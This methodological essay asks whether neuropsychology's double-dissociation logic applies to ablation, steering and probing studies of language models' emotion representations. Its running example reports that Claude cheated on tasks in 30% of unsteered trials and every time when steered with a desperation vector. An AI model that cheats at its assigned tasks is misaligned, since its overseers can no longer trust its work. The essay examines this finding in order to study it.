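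In *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool for Assessing the Number of Cognitive Systems?* (2014), the psychologist F. Gregory Ashby argued that psychologists had wrongly assumed that separate curves rule out every model in which only one parameter varies. Ashby (2019) went further and claimed that no state-trace plot gives any information about the number of systems. A reply, *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood*, defends the method as a useful part of theory testing but agrees that it cannot by itself decide between theories.

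The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The invented results above would refute the claim that one desperation variable controls both cheating and wording through monotonic effects, but they would not show that the model has two emotion systems.

### Inference to the best explanation

These counterexamples refute the claim that a double dissociation logically implies separate systems, but Davies argues that few neuropsychologists ever made that claim. He and Coltheart treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which researchers compare the available theories and prefer the one that best accounts for all the evidence. Davies remarks that nobody publishes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times don't prove theories either.

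On this reading, a double dissociation supports the theory of separate systems if that theory predicts it well and rival theories predict it badly. The networks of Plaut and others matter because they provide new rival theories. Bullinaria and Chater likewise concluded that double dissociations are useful evidence but have no special status compared with other data.

Research on reading provides an example of a double dissociation. After a brain injury, the patient KT could read regular words and made-up words perfectly but could read only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. To explain this, Coltheart proposed that people have two routes from print to speech. One route looks up whole words, and readers need it for irregular words such as "pint". The other applies rules for turning letters into sounds, and readers need it for made-up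 words such as "slint".

Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged the need for two routes by training a single network on 2,897 words. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones, but was worse than people at made-up words. Later networks largely corrected that weakness. When Bullinaria damaged single-route networks of this kind, they lost the ability to pronounce irregular words, as KT had, but never showed WB's pattern.

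Plaut and his colleagues then added a second route, through meaning. In their model the direct route handles irregular words as well as made-up ones, so the two routes overlap much more than Coltheart's do. They proposed that people differ before injury in how much they rely on each route, which would explain why some patients with damaged knowledge of meaning still read irregular words well.

The double dissociation was strong evidence against the single-route networks, though it did not settle which model was right. Researchers on both sides now use two routes of some kind. WB's half of the pattern was the stronger evidence against the single-route networks. Chater argues more generally that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

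On the explanatory reading, a double dissociation between a language model's wording and its behaviour is informative only to the extent that researchers have tested alternative explanations. They would need to check whether a single emotion representation could produce the same results through ordinary differences in how wording and behaviour depend on it.

### What "separate" can mean

Two abilities are separate in the strongest sense if each has its own module and doesn't use the other's. A language model built this way would have one mechanism for emotional wording and another for emotionally driven choices. One would expect a double dissociation from such a model, but also from several other kinds of model.

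Two abilities can instead depend on separate routes from a common source. A model might have one representation of desperation that affects its wording through some later components and its choices through others. Blocking either route would change one output and spare the other, while removing the source would change both. A double dissociation between wording and behaviour is therefore compatible with a single internal state driving both. To find a common source, researchers would have to intervene earlier in the computation and check whether wording and choices change together.

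A weaker sense comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg's *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures* (2001). Two processes are separately modifiable if one factor affects only process *A* and another affects only process *B*. Sternberg uses this test to divide a complex activity into its component processes, and distinguishes that approach from comparing different tasks.

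Sternberg also distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one process, from composite measures, which reflect several. The time someone takes to answer a question is composite if it includes both understanding the question and choosing a reply. A change in that time does not by itself show which process changed.

An experimenter can sometimes modify two processes separately even if they share the same location. In a language model, two directions can involve the same units and still be at right angles, so adding a vector along one leaves the measurement along the other unchanged. If later layers used one direction for wording and the other for choices, an experimenter could change either output alone.

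## Can ablation and steering stand in for brain damage?

Ablation and steering can partly stand in for brain damage. Researchers can damage a language model far more precisely than an injury damages a brain, but their interventions can also put it into states that no ordinary text would produce. Experiments on models therefore satisfy some of neuropsychology's assumptions better than studies of patients do, and others worse.

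The neuropsychology paper *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986) relies on four assumptions. Modularity means that the mind has separable components, and fractionation means that brain damage can impair one of them and spare the rest. Transparency means that everything outside the damaged part works as it did before, and is closely related to Coltheart's subtractivity. Universality means that people share the same cognitive architecture, which the argument from double dissociations also requires.

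### Do results from one model apply to others?

*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticises how neuropsychologists use the universality assumption. A single patient can prove that a pattern of abilities is possible, which matters if everyone had thought it impossible, but cannot show that the pattern is typical. Researchers who generalise from one patient tacitly assume that people's minds varied very little before injury.

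Identical copies avoid this problem within one language model, but not when researchers generalise from one model to another. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of one set of weights in one layer. Another language model then checked the damaged models' text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage.

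The mix of symptoms was similar across three families of models, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means identical proportions. The number of symptoms varied much more. Training a model to follow instructions reduced the number by 81%, and damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms. A lesion that seems to spare an ability in a large model might therefore impair it in a smaller one.

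Roll and colleagues also found that the damaged models had a very different mix of symptoms from human patients. An ablated model is not a good simulation of a patient, even if researchers can reason about both in the same way.

### Does the rest of the model work as before?

Patients may have months to relearn old skills between an injury and a test. A language model can't do this, because researchers keep its remaining weights fixed, but its other components may still compensate for the ablated one.

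Suppose a model cheats whenever the total support for cheating exceeds 4, and two components contribute 5 each. Removing either one leaves a total of 5, so the model still cheats. An experimenter who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the model needs at least one of them to cheat.

These two components are redundant, and each contributes 5 whether or not the other is there. In compensation, by contrast, a component contributes more because another has stopped. This can happen without any learning, because later layers work on the sum of what earlier layers have produced. Damage to one layer therefore changes the input to every layer after it, and some of those layers may respond by supplying what is missing. Researchers who study the inner workings of models call this self-repair.

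Redundancy would explain why Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers of the seven-billion-parameter model before symptoms appeared. When they zeroed a quarter of one type of weight in several layers at once, 41% of the model's answers contained repetition loops.

In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found that damage in different places can have the same effect. They added noise to one layer at a time of a 40-layer model that can process images, and had it name 175 pictures under each of 4,840 combinations of layer, extent and noise strength. They then trained a second network to infer the damage from the errors. It could estimate the extent and strength, but identified the layer only approximately. Even so, applying its estimates to a fresh copy of the model reproduced the original pattern of errors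 in 81.4% of cases. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy across layers, but they did not measure whether any layer changed its contribution to compensate for the damage.

If a model behaves normally after researchers ablate an emotion vector, the vector may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or something else in the model may have compensated for its loss.

Ablation can also make an unimportant component look essential. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero. Setting one to zero may therefore give later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. This risk is greatest for a few units whose activations are up to twenty times as large as others in the same layer. An experimenter looking for units that respond differently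 to two kinds of text could easily pick these, zero them, and mistake the resulting collapse for the loss of a specific ability.

Mean ablation is gentler, because it replaces an activation with its average. For an emotion direction, this adds one term to the formula for ablation:

*h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* + *mu*

where *m* is the average value of *h*·*u* over ordinary text. Activation patching goes a step further and inserts the value that the same component had on a different prompt, perhaps a calmer version of the original. The model really does produce that value in some circumstances.

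The method used to damage a network can affect the result. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes simulations of two brain diseases in which severing connections dims a network's representations and adding noise distorts them. If researchers ablated one emotion vector, steered with another and found opposite effects, the contrast might therefore come from the methods rather than the emotions. The choice of method does not always matter, since Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their averages instead of zeros.

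### Necessary or sufficient?

Because steering adds activation, it tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce an effect. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary.

In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the desperation vector was enough to make Claude cheat every time. Claude also cheated in 30% of unsteered trials, but it might have done so for some other reason. To test whether desperation caused that cheating, researchers would have to remove the vector from unsteered trials and see whether the rate falls.

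Subtracting an emotion vector differs from ablating it. Suppose that *h*·*u* is 3 when a model is under pressure and 0 when it isn't. Ablation changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the 0 alone. Subtracting 3*u* also changes the 3 to 0, but it changes the 0 to −3, which might amount to adding an opposite emotion.

A direction can carry information without being necessary for the task. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. In each network they found one direction that tracked motion and another that tracked colour, and each accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in what it tracked. Deleting either direction changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a set of 15 directions chosen for their role in the motion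 task reduced accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour. Deleting a single emotion vector might likewise leave most of what a model uses intact.

A brain area that is necessary for one ability may also be used for others. Lesion studies assume that an area is necessary for an ability if damage to it impairs that ability. *From Action to Cognition* argues that this assumption is compatible with evidence that brain areas have many functions, because lesion studies have mainly identified components of the mind rather than specialised areas of the brain.

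### Are abilities separable inside language models?

Some neuroscientists think the brain processes language separately from reasoning and general knowledge. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with two to eight billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and five functional tasks, such as naming the capital of France.

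For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that can perform the task almost unaided. To test one, they ran the model on the normal prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered prompt) / (full model's score − score on altered prompt)

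For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. For each pair of circuits, they then measured what fraction of the connections in either circuit appeared in both, and how well each circuit performed the other's task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
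|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap of 0.11 between formal and functional circuits is weak evidence of separate systems, because two formal circuits hardly overlapped more. Faithfulness showed a clearer division, although all the values were low. Likewise, if a model's circuits for emotional wording and for cheating shared few connections, that would mean little unless two circuits for emotional wording shared many more.

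Abilities that share units may still use different directions, so Saha and colleagues look for subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations, and remove one at a time. They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss − larger side effect (or 0 if this is negative)

Suppose that removing subspace A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B. Removing subspace B lowers it by 5 points on task A and 50 on task B. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

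A positive index guarantees a crossover, because each task's score must fall more after its own lesion than after the other one. A crossover can also occur when the index is 0. Suppose removing A lowers the score by 20 points on task A and 30 on task B, and removing B lowers it by 5 on task A and 60 on task B. Each score still falls more after the task's own lesion, but the index is 0 because the smaller intended loss, 20, is less than the larger side effect, 30.

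In one type of network trained on eleven tasks, Saha and colleagues compared the task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The index was 0.00 when they removed individual units, 0.37 when they removed subspaces at right angles to each other, and 0.47 when the subspaces no longer had to be at right angles.

To test whether their search was flexible enough to find a dissociation anywhere, the researchers shuffled the correct answers in the motion and colour experiment before searching for subspaces. The average index fell from 0.261 to 0.010. The researchers also failed to separate tasks that share much of their computation.

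Saha and colleagues showed that language models place sentences with similar grammar close together in one subspace and sentences with similar meanings close together in another. This is evidence that the models represent grammar and meaning separately. The study did not ablate the models, so it is not evidence that removing one would spare the other.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports lesions in 11 language models, meant to imitate Broca's aphasia (broken grammar) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but irrelevant speech). The researchers had each model tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They switched off attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, until a classifier trained on patients' speech recognised the intended type of aphasia. This worked in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's.

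The two kinds of lesion behind this apparent double dissociation had a lot in common. Typically, 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other one, and across all the pairs the overlap was three times what chance would produce. On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had found heads that gave the right result on one story when lesioned, but it had not found heads responsible for one kind of language ability.

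Steering worked better. The researchers subtracted the average activations for healthy people's transcripts from those for patients' and added the result to intact models. On new prompts, the classifier recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 answers. The Broca and Wernicke directions were still very similar, with typical cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, because both mostly represented aphasic speech in general. Once the researchers removed that shared part, the remainders pointed away from each other. Two emotion vectors could also share a large component, such as general unpleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions, which should remove some of it.

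### General damage

An intervention may impair an ability only because it impairs the model as a whole. This is a resource artefact in which the shared resource is the model's general ability to function.

In an extreme case from *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, removing 1% of the parameters that mattered across languages raised one model's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 6.75 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The damaged model did far worse than random guessing, which would have given a perplexity of about 150,000, the size of its vocabulary.

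Across the study's six models, the same kind of lesion reduced the ability to predict people's brain activity by 60%. The researchers also tested models with randomly chosen parameters removed, but that control can rule out general damage only if the random lesion harms the model as badly. Their other lesions are more informative. Removing parameters especially important for one language left the models working but harmed predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of that language, a pattern that general damage would not easily produce.

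Steering can cause general damage too. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write single sentences while they steered it towards joy or anger. Three people rated 80 of the sentences without knowing how the model had been steered.

| Steered towards | Emotional tone (1 = negative, 10 = positive) | Coherence (1 = unintelligible, 10 = natural) |
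|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The joyful sentences were mostly fluent, while the angry ones were garbled, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. In half of the trials, the anger vector was the joy vector with its sign reversed. The two vectors had the same length, so equal length does not guarantee equal disruption. Choi and Weber suggest that either steering towards anger pushed the activations into a region the model had never encountered, or post-training had weakened the model's representations of negative emotions.

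If the model had also failed a task while steered towards anger, nobody could tell whether anger or incoherence was responsible.

### Controls for general damage

The simplest control is a random direction of equal norm, which means a vector of the same length as the emotion vector but pointing in a random direction. If *g* is a list of random numbers and *cv* is the steering vector, the control is

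*r* = ‖*cv*‖ *g*/‖*g*‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the emotion vector. With the 8,192 dimensions of the Llama model, the cosine between them would typically be about 0.01, so the control adds almost none of the emotion. Researchers should try many random directions and check whether the emotion vector's effect stands out from the whole set.

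In the aphasia study, the researchers tried to reverse the effects of their lesions by steering in the opposite direction. This removed the aphasic style in 95% of attempts, but steering in random directions of equal norm did so in 91%. Most of the resulting answers were scrambled, not healthy. Without this control, readers might have taken the 95% as evidence that the researchers had found the direction responsible for the deficit.

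Equal length may still be too weak a test, because a model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. A random direction matched for disruption solves this problem. Researchers adjust its strength until it does as much general harm as the emotion vector, for example by raising perplexity on neutral text by the same amount. These invented results show the difference:

| Intervention | Cheating rate | Rise in perplexity on neutral text |
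|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 |
| Emotion vector | 80% | 2.0 |
| Random direction, equal norm | 32% | 0.3 |
| Random direction, matched for disruption | 75% | 2.0 |

The control matched on perplexity shows that disruption of any kind would account for most of the emotion vector's effect, which seems large and specific when compared with the equal-norm control. Research on the pain direction has also used matched controls. However, two interventions can raise perplexity equally and still harm other abilities to different degrees, so it helps to match on more than one measure.

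Researchers can also check for general damage with dose-response curves, which plot the behaviour of interest, such as cheating, and an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic, at many steering strengths. General damage is an unlikely cause if cheating rises while arithmetic stays intact, but a more likely one if cheating rises only as arithmetic collapses. Choi and Weber used a single strength, so we cannot tell from their results whether weaker steering towards anger would have produced readable angry sentences.

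## How can impure or insensitive measures create a dissociation?

A dissociation is a difference between two measures, so a fault in either measure can create one. A measure is impure if it reflects processes besides the one researchers want to study, and insensitive if it misses real changes. Even a perfectly precise intervention would not remove either fault.

### One reply can count as expression or behaviour

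Psychologists call the first fault task impurity. The memory researcher Moscovitch accepted that probably no memory test is "process-pure", but thought some tests still depend mainly on one kind of process.

The problem is worse with language models because their wording, self-reports and actions are all text. A model presses a button or ends a conversation by writing a few tokens that other software treats as a command.

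In the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," the apology is emotional wording and the refusal is behaviour. If steering raises the number of such replies from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same replies because they score them differently. One who counts every "sorry" as emotional wording will conclude that wording and behaviour changed together, while one who ignores stock apologies will conclude that only behaviour changed.

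Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the scoring rule in advance and by choosing actions that need no emotional phrasing, such as picking one of two files to delete.

### Separating controlled from automatic expression

The psychologist Larry Jacoby thought that researchers should give the same test under two opposing instructions instead of looking for pure tests. The idea grew out of experiments in which volunteers read a list of names, understanding that nobody on it was famous, and later judged which names in a longer list belonged to famous people. Those who had read the first list while distracted called its names famous more often than they did new names. They presumably no longer consciously remembered reading the names but still found them familiar.

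Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure, published in 1991, turns this into two equations. To apply them to a language model, suppose that researchers tell it first to show emotion in its replies and then to withhold it. Let *C* be the probability that its expression follows the instruction, and *A* the probability that emotion appears automatically, whatever the instruction. Then

P(emotion when told to show it) = *C* + (1 − *C*)*A*

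P(emotion when told to withhold it) = (1 − *C*)*A*

In the first case, emotion appears if control works, or if control fails and the emotion slips out anyway. In the second, it appears only if control fails and the emotion slips out. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C*, and dividing the second by 1 − *C* gives *A*. Here are some invented results:

| Condition | Emotion when told to show it | Emotion when told to withhold it | *C* | *A* |
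|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Steering | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Steering seems to have strengthened the automatic influence and left control alone. But the equations assume that the two processes are independent, so that emotion is just as likely to arise automatically when control works as when it fails. Without that assumption, all we know is that

*A* = P(emotion when told to withhold it) + overlap

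where the overlap is the proportion of replies in which control works and the automatic influence is also present. Independence sets the overlap at *C* × *A*, which is 0.30 without steering. The same data would fit any overlap from 0 to 0.60, and therefore any *A* from 0.20 to 0.80. If steering had merely reduced the overlap from 0.40 to 0.30, *A* would be 0.60 in both rows and the dissociation would disappear.

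Independence is doubtful in a language model, because a very sad prompt could make sadness more likely to slip into the output and also make the instruction harder to follow. The equations also assume that *A* is the same under both instructions, but an instruction to hide sadness mentions sadness, which may activate the model's representation of it.

Memory researchers have had similar difficulties. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports experiments that varied the mix of items on the test and whether people gave the test their full attention. Both changes affected the estimates of familiarity, which should have stayed the same if familiarity worked automatically. *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* (Jacoby, 1998) found that the process-dissociation procedure gave the expected results when people retrieved the studied words directly, but paradoxical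 results when they first generated possible answers and then checked whether they recognised them. The procedure's equations therefore depend on how people do the task, and we cannot assume that a language model does it in the required way.

### Does asking about a state change it?

Self-reports have an additional problem because the question becomes part of the text that the model processes. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left the questions and answers out of the continuing conversation to keep them from affecting later turns.

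They did not record a single digit as the rating. They took the probability that the model gave to each digit and calculated the average:

rating = 0 × *p*(0) + 1 × *p*(1) + … + 9 × *p*(9)

They also trained a probe for each of the four states and read it twice, once across the reply that preceded the question and once at the start of the answer.

| | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
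|---|---|---|
| Change in rating for each standard deviation of the probe, averaged over models | 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations | 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations |
| Variation in ratings that the probe explained, where the two were significantly and positively related | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The ratings therefore had little to do with the state the researchers wanted to measure. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the matching probe readings fell. An experimenter could easily report this as a dissociation between what models say and what happens inside them.

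The question about feelings may itself cause much of the mismatch. It moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the reading just as far, so the shift does not depend on asking about feelings. The shift also need not mean that the model became happier or sadder, since asking for a single digit changes the context in many ways.

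The relationship may have been stronger after the question partly because the probe detected the coming rating, which the model was already computing when the researchers took the second reading. Steering gave better evidence that the probed directions matter, because it moved the ratings the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state.

The ratings were also impure. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. One Llama model's happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the happiness probe. Larger models did no better, although the study included none above 27 billion parameters.

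Experimenters who compare a model's self-reports with its internal states should read the probe both before and after asking for the self-report, because otherwise they may be comparing two different moments. They should also ask an unrelated question in the same format as a control.

### Floors, ceilings and discriminating power

A sensitivity artefact, unlike a resource artefact, can arise even when an intervention changes two abilities equally, because one measure detects the change less well than the other.

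The most obvious cause is a test so easy that everyone gets nearly everything right (a ceiling effect), or so hard that everyone gets nearly everything wrong (a floor effect). Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, point out that healthy people who score close to 100% on two tests reveal almost nothing about how performance on either test would decline after an injury.

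*Illusions of Normality* examines the evidence that brain damage can separately impair the naming of living and non-living things. In the vast majority of past cases, researchers had no control data or used unsuitable controls, such as people who scored at ceiling or did not match the patient. The paper concludes that nobody had convincingly demonstrated a double dissociation between the two kinds of naming, though it does not deny that such deficits exist.

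Language models often use so little emotional wording that a measure of it has almost no room to fall. A programming assistant, for example, seldom writes in capital letters. Researchers can avoid some of these floor effects by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to emotional words, as Martorell and Bianchi did with digits, instead of counting the emotional words it writes.

Measures can differ in sensitivity even when neither is at the floor or ceiling. In schizophrenia research, patients did worse than healthy people on most tests, and researchers took an especially large gap on one test as evidence of a specific deficit. In the 1970s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman pointed out that tests differ in discriminating power, meaning how well they separate more able people from less able ones. A test with more discriminating power will show a larger gap even if patients are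 equally impaired in the abilities that the tests measure.

Discriminating power depends partly on difficulty, because a test that is far too easy or too hard separates nobody. It also depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences instead of random error. If *d* is the true effect in standard deviations of the underlying ability, the observed effect is

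observed effect = *d* × √reliability

Suppose steering changes a model's actions and its wording by half a standard deviation each. The measure of actions has a reliability of 0.9, while the measure of wording, perhaps a rating by another model, has a reliability of 0.3. The observed effects are about 0.47 and 0.27 standard deviations. With 50 prompts in each condition, the expected test statistics are 2.4 and 1.4, and researchers usually require about 2 for significance. They would probably report that steering changed the model's actions but not its wording.

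The Chapmans recommended matching tests for discriminating power before comparing deficits. Researchers can do this for a language model by first checking that both measures can detect an intervention that should affect both, such as telling the model to act and sound desperate.

### When a change of scale removes the difference

An intervention can also appear to affect one measure more than another only because of the scale used, a problem the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described in 1978. A difference between the two effects is a statistical interaction, and some interactions disappear when the measures are rescaled.

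Suppose that steering raises a model's cheating rate from 50% to 80%, and the share of its replies with emotional wording from 2% to 7.5%. Cheating has gone up by 30 percentage points and emotional wording by only 5.5. Now convert the percentages into odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

| | Odds before | Odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
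| Cheating | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Emotional wording | 0.020 | 0.081 | × 4 |

The two effects are equal on the odds scale. This scale is reasonable for a language model because adding a fixed amount to a token's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. The same increase in score can therefore change the probability of a common behaviour a lot and that of a rare one very little.

Loftus's argument does not apply to a crossover, which depends only on the order of the scores. A change of scale also cannot create an effect where the underlying probability stayed exactly the same. But experimenters usually have a small measured effect rather than a proven zero, so his objection applies to many single dissociations.

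### How unusual is a gap between two scores?

Even if two measures are equally sensitive, chance can produce a high score on one and a low score on the other. How often this happens depends on how strongly the two scores normally correlate.

Bates and colleagues looked at how well 157 patients could name objects and actions, two abilities that reportedly dissociate after brain damage. The scores had a correlation of 0.84. Only 20 patients were above average on one and below average on the other, compared with about 79 expected if the abilities were unrelated. None were a full standard deviation above average on one and a full standard deviation below on the other, compared with nine or ten expected.

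To judge whether a gap is unusual, one can convert both scores to standard deviations from the average, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and divide the difference by its own standard deviation:

(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √(2 − 2*r*)

where *r* is the correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of at least 1.5 standard deviations becomes much more common as the correlation falls:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap of 1.5 or more |
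|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.8% |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 19% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 29% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Bates and colleagues found between understanding sentences and repeating them. They warn that a low correlation can come from unreliable tests as well as from separate abilities. Two tests of the same ability would correlate at only 0.35 if each had a reliability of 0.35. Someone who compared the effects of 100 steering vectors on two such measures would expect about nine large gaps in each direction from random error alone, so a double dissociation could easily appear by chance.

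Neuropsychologists traditionally diagnosed a classical dissociation when a patient was impaired on one task and within the normal range on the other. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, tested this rule on simulated people, and it often found dissociations in healthy ones. Error rates were low when they also required the difference between the two scores to be unusual among healthy people.

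Measurement error can make a patient with equal deficits on both tasks appear to have a dissociation. If the patient's true ability on each task lies exactly at the cutoff for impairment, and the errors on the two tests are independent, one score will fall below the cutoff and the other above it half of the time. For strong dissociations, Crawford and Garthwaite found in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies* that two methods of diagnosis rarely misclassified healthy people.

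With a language model, the unsteered runs that establish its normal range can also supply the normal correlation between wording and actions.

### Emotion words and emotional situations

A probe for fury may respond to the word "furious" instead of the emotion. This could produce a false double dissociation between the probe and behaviour. A dictionary entry for "furious" would raise the probe reading without changing the model's actions. A story of betrayal that contains no emotion words might change the model's actions without affecting the probe reading.

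*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether models represent emotion when a text contains no emotion words. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that suggest one of eight emotions only through the situation. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph stands near a small urn. He paired these scenes with 96 neutral ones and compared them with 80 texts that named emotions. The study tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each before and after instruction tuning.

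He trained one set of probes to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones and another to tell the eight emotions apart. He scored them by AUROC, which for two categories is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On the scenes without emotion words, the results were:

| Model | Detecting emotion | Telling emotions apart | Gap in percentage points |
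|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 0.987 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.1 |

When the texts did contain emotion words, the probes could tell the eight emotions apart almost perfectly. Keeman concluded that models have one mechanism that detects emotional significance without relying on emotion words, and another that identifies the emotion and relies partly on them.

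The results are good evidence that these models do more than detect emotion words. The detection probe was also not just responding to vivid writing, since the average probability it assigned to a text being emotional was 0.04 for 24 detailed but unemotional narratives and 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

The evidence for two mechanisms is much weaker. Telling grief from fear is harder than telling grief from no emotion, so a single representation of emotion could produce the gap if missing words made it slightly less distinct. Detection was at ceiling, so a modest loss would not show. The probes also had 96 emotional scenes for learning detection, but only 12 for each emotion. The gap shrank in the larger models, as one would expect if performance on the harder task were catching up with performance on the easier one.

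Keeman's other experiments do not show that naming and detection use different parts of the model. When he disabled one attention layer in the smallest instruction-trained model, its accuracy at naming emotions fell by 52.5% with emotion words and 91.7% without them, but both figures measure only naming.

He also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the models as they processed scenes without such words. In the models he highlights, this succeeded in 7 of 8 cases (87.5%) when the emotions matched and in all 17 cases when they differed. He inferred that the copied activations carried a general signal of emotional importance, which helped the model recognise the emotion in the scene. But the samples are small, and the difference comes from a single failure. He also defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, success with differing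 emotions would mean that the activations carried a specific emotion, which contradicts his conclusion.

A better test would remove the direction that separates emotional from neutral scenes and check whether the model can still tell the eight emotions apart. A second intervention would need to remove what distinguishes the eight emotions and check whether the model can still tell emotional scenes from neutral ones.

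*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 more items for such tests, including 192 scenes without emotion words and a neutral twin for each. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its twin, the fund has grown by 4% and he updates a spreadsheet. Another 48 scenes are milder, and 48 more are vivid descriptions without human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass.

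To check the collection, he used a small classifier trained to recognise emotions in online comments. It gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for their neutral counterparts. But it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words.

Keeman sees the same split between detecting and identifying emotion here. However, the classifier scored below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among its seven labels. This suggests a systematic preference for wrong answers, and the classifier did favour disgust for most of the emotions. It also had fewer labels than there were target emotions. The probes in the earlier study did far better on the same kind of scene, so the scenes contain more information about the emotion than this classifier's answers show.

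He also asks whether the desperation vector that made Claude cheat represents desperation or just the word "desperate" and related words. Sofroniew and colleagues banned the word and its direct synonyms from the stories, but related expressions could still have appeared. Testing the vector on Keeman's scenes would be a useful check.

### Unable to tell, or reluctant to say?

A measure can also seem insensitive because the model is reluctant to give a certain answer. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each case produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, or criterion. Let *H* be the hit rate, the proportion of yes answers when the signal is present, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the proportion when it is absent. Then

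*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without the signal. The criterion, *c*, is positive if the observer demands a lot of evidence before saying yes and negative if the observer says yes readily.

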